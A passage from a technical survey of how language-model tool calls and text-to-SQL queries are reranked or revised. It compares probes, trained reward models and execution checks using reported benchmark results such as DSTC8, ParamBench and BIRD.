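The scorer raised accuracy on DSTC8 by 5.93 points without adding any candidates, so the whole gain came from reordering them. (The paper's text gives 6.15 points, a difference of about one call in 489.) The gain is a modest part of what better ordering could achieve, although the 73% ceiling comes from lists of ten candidates, and lists of four contain fewer correct calls.

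On DSTC8, the scorer alone helped more than the constraints alone. Together they added 8.39 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests they mostly corrected different calls. On API Bank, the constraints helped far more, and the scorer then added 1.75 points, or 5.76 if the constrained baseline was 58.65%.

### Reading the model's internal state

Yu and colleagues take their second score from the model that writes the call. At each position, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it derives the next-token probabilities. Just before the model writes an argument's value, a classifier called a probe takes this state as input and estimates the chance that the value will be correct. The probe is a logistic regression, which weights the numbers, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Yu and colleagues train it on sampled values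 that they have compared with the right answers.

Within the dataset it was trained on, the probe had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for log probability. This comparison covers values from many prompts, so it doesn't show which score is better at ranking the candidates for a single prompt. To test that, Yu and colleagues sampled calls from Qwen3-14B on ParamBench, their benchmark of cloud-network calls. Greedy decoding got 28.3% of the calls right. Choosing the candidate with the highest average probe score raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, while choosing by log probability lowered it.

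Both scores came from the same model and ranked the same candidates, so this is unusually direct evidence against ranking by likelihood. The hidden states contained information about correctness that the log probabilities lacked. However, the probe had the advantage of training on labeled answers. The model was also a base model, and Yu and colleagues left base models out of a later test because those models' greedy output often could not be parsed. Part of the gain may therefore have come from avoiding broken formatting.

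Two other methods do more than rerank the candidates, so they can produce a call that was not in the list. One takes each argument's value from the candidate with the best probe score for that argument, and added 7.5 points on the same list. The other starts with the greedy call and removes doubtful arguments. For models trained further on their own filtered answers, the full set of methods added an average of 4.6 points. In two of these runs, the best method only chose among whole candidates, adding 3.4 points on ParamBench and 1.2 on ComplexFuncBench, a set of multi-step requests.

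The probe's score for a whole call has a weakness that matters for the restaurant search. It averages the estimates $r_j$ for the $m$ arguments that the call contains:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j$$

A missing argument has no estimate, so it cannot lower the average. Suppose the probe gives the city and the cuisine 0.95 each and the price range 0.80. Candidate 3, which omits the price range, would score 0.95, and the correct candidate 5 would score 0.90. The average would rank the incomplete candidate above the correct one even though the probe rated every value correctly.

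### Scorers trained on other models' mistakes

Yin and Neubig reranked beams, as did FANTASE, while Yu and colleagues and the more recent studies below used samples. A beam is already in likelihood order, so any gain from reranking it is an improvement on that order. Studies of samples usually compare against greedy decoding or a single sample, so their gains come from both having more candidates and choosing well among them.

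Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, trained scorers for tool calls with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They had 11 open models answer requests with known correct calls, kept the wrong answers, and built 180,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. They replaced function and argument names with random strings first, so that the models would make typical mistakes instead of repeating answers from their own training data. The scorer gives each response $y$ a single number $r(x, y)$, and training raises the probability that the correct response $y_+$ beats the wrong one $y_-$:

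$$p(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-))}}$$

Like a globally normalized model, the scorer judges the whole call at once.

At run time, the scorer chose among 32 samples. With the largest scorer, Qwen3-0.6B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% with greedy decoding to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B reached with greedy decoding. This pairing relies heavily on the scorer, which is more than 20 times as large as the model that writes the calls. The gain was 6.8 points for Qwen3-8B and only 2.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model specialized in tool calls.

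Agarwal and colleagues also counted errors by type for Qwen3-1.7B on single-turn requests from the Berkeley benchmark.

| Error | Greedy decoding | Best of 32 by the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 321 | 231 |
| Call made when no function fits, or a similar misjudgment | 185 | 210 |
| Malformed syntax | 86 | 34 |
| Wrong function name | 62 | 39 |
| Missing optional argument | 36 | 26 |
| Wrong type of value | 31 | 24 |
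| Wrong number of functions | 21 | 9 |

Constrained decoding could also have prevented the malformed calls, but not most of the wrong values or the missing optional arguments. The scorer reduced both by 28%. But it tended to score a call higher than no call even when the right response was to make none, so these errors increased.

Reranking sometimes made a strong model worse. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, which specializes in tool calls, fell from 67% to 61.6% on multi-turn requests when the largest scorer chose its answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared the scorer with greedy decoding and majority voting, but not with ranking the same samples by likelihood. Their results show that a trained scorer can choose well, but not how much worse likelihood would have done.

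### Thirty-two queries for one question

The gap between the chosen answer and the best one available is clearest in text-to-SQL. In *GradeSQL*, Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2025) drew 32 queries from OmniSQL-7B, a model trained to write SQL, for each of 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark with large databases.

To train a scorer, they sampled queries for the training questions, ran them, and labeled each one by whether it returned the same result as the reference. They then trained another copy of OmniSQL-7B to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a query is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the query's score. The table shows execution accuracy, in percent, for different numbers of samples.

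| Samples | Execution check | Majority vote | Trained scorer | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.89 | 63.89 | 63.89 | 63.89 |
| 2 | 64.86 | 64.41 | 66.04 | 68.84 |
| 5 | 65.38 | 65.97 | 67.47 | 73.79 |
| 10 | 65.71 | 66.69 | 68.64 | 76.99 |
| 32 | 66.04 | 66.95 | 68.90 | 80.57 |

With 32 samples, the scorer gained 5.01 of the 16.68 points available, or 30%. For another 11.67% of questions, the samples included a correct query but the scorer chose a wrong one. Going from 10 to 32 samples raised the highest possible accuracy by 3.58 points but the scorer's accuracy by only 0.26. The larger sample includes more correct queries, but also more wrong ones that look right.

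The ceiling may be somewhat too high, since a set of 32 queries is more likely than a single query to include one that returns the right rows by accident. Like Agarwal and colleagues, Tritto and colleagues did not rank the samples by likelihood, so the gap measures how hard it is to select a correct query but does not show that likelihood caused the failures.

A larger scorer did not close the gap, reaching 69.23% with 14 billion parameters and 68.19% with 32 billion. The form of training mattered more than size, as the 7-billion-parameter scorer reached 66.95%, no better than majority voting, when it learned through a separate yes-or-no classifier instead of writing its answer as a word.

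### What running a query can reveal

The execution check in the table gives a query 0 if it fails to run, 0.5 if it runs but returns no rows, and 1 if it returns at least one row. It then picks at random among the queries with the highest score. This removes broken queries, but many wrong queries also return rows. Candidate 3 in the restaurant search, for example, would score 1. A correct query can also return no rows, for example if no restaurant meets the user's conditions, and the check would then score a wrong query that returns rows above it.

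Giving a trained scorer the returned rows did not help either. With Qwen2.5-7B as the scorer, Tritto and colleagues got 68.19% when they gave it only the query, 67.73% with the query and its result, and 66.75% with only the result. To judge a result, the scorer still has to infer what the user wanted.

Running candidates is also riskier for API calls than for read-only queries. A developer can run ten restaurant searches and discard nine of the results, but running ten candidate bookings could reserve ten tables.

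Execution is more useful for finding equivalent queries. Han, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *R3-SQL* that a scorer can give different scores to two queries that return the same result, much as a language model gives different probabilities to different spellings of one call. Their system groups queries that return the same result and ranks the groups. A second model compares pairs of queries from different groups, and a group ranks higher the more groups it clearly beats. Group size and the score of the group's best query break ties.

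With candidates from the same 32-billion-parameter model on BIRD, R3-SQL reached 75.03%, compared with 73.14% for scoring each query separately and 73.34% for comparing individual queries. These figures exclude questions whose reference query returns nothing, so they are not directly comparable with those of Tritto and colleagues.

### Scorers and unfamiliar schemas

A scorer is trained on particular functions and kinds of mistakes, and it can fail when these change. ParamBench partly tests this, because none of its 24 test functions are among the 57 in the training set. The probe still worked there, but all of these functions belong to cloud networking. On NESTFUL, which is outside that field, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues therefore train a new probe for every dataset, each specific to one model and one sampling temperature. Wang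 and colleagues also expect developers to retrain FANTASE's scorer for a new field.

What the scorer is trained to predict may also matter. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to score each tool call separately, as FANTASE's scorer does. It learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They switched to a model that reads two responses, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. In 823 tests of tool use, using this model to choose among samples was up to 3.2 points more accurate than taking a single response.

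A scorer can still work on new functions, since Agarwal and colleagues' scorers improved many models on benchmarks outside the training data. General-purpose scorers, trained mostly on ordinary text, were much less consistent at telling correct calls from wrong ones.

### When the correct call is not in the list

Rescoring cannot recover a correct call that is missing from the list. On ATIS, the reranker caused only 6 of the 49 errors left after reranking. In another 10, the list did not contain the correct formula, and 20 more involved phrasings that the small training set did not cover.

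One remedy for a list with no correct query is to generate a new list. In R3-SQL, a language model first judges whether the list contains a correct query. If it finds none, the system discards the list, draws a larger set of queries and keeps the highest-scoring ones. This raised in-list accuracy by 3.92 points. Deciding whether to replace the list depends on the same kind of judgment as reranking, because the model has to recognize a correct query to know that one is missing.

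Another remedy is to revise a call, which can give it an argument that none of the original candidates had. The judge that Li and colleagues trained can critique a single response, and the original model uses the critique to revise that response. Revision added 11.4 points on the same 823 tests, while choosing among samples added at most 3.2.

Labeled examples can also improve the model that writes the calls. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and on DSTC8 it did about as well with ordinary beam search as the larger, untrained one did with the scorer. When both used constraints, the trained model reached 62.78% and the larger model with the scorer reached 48.88%.
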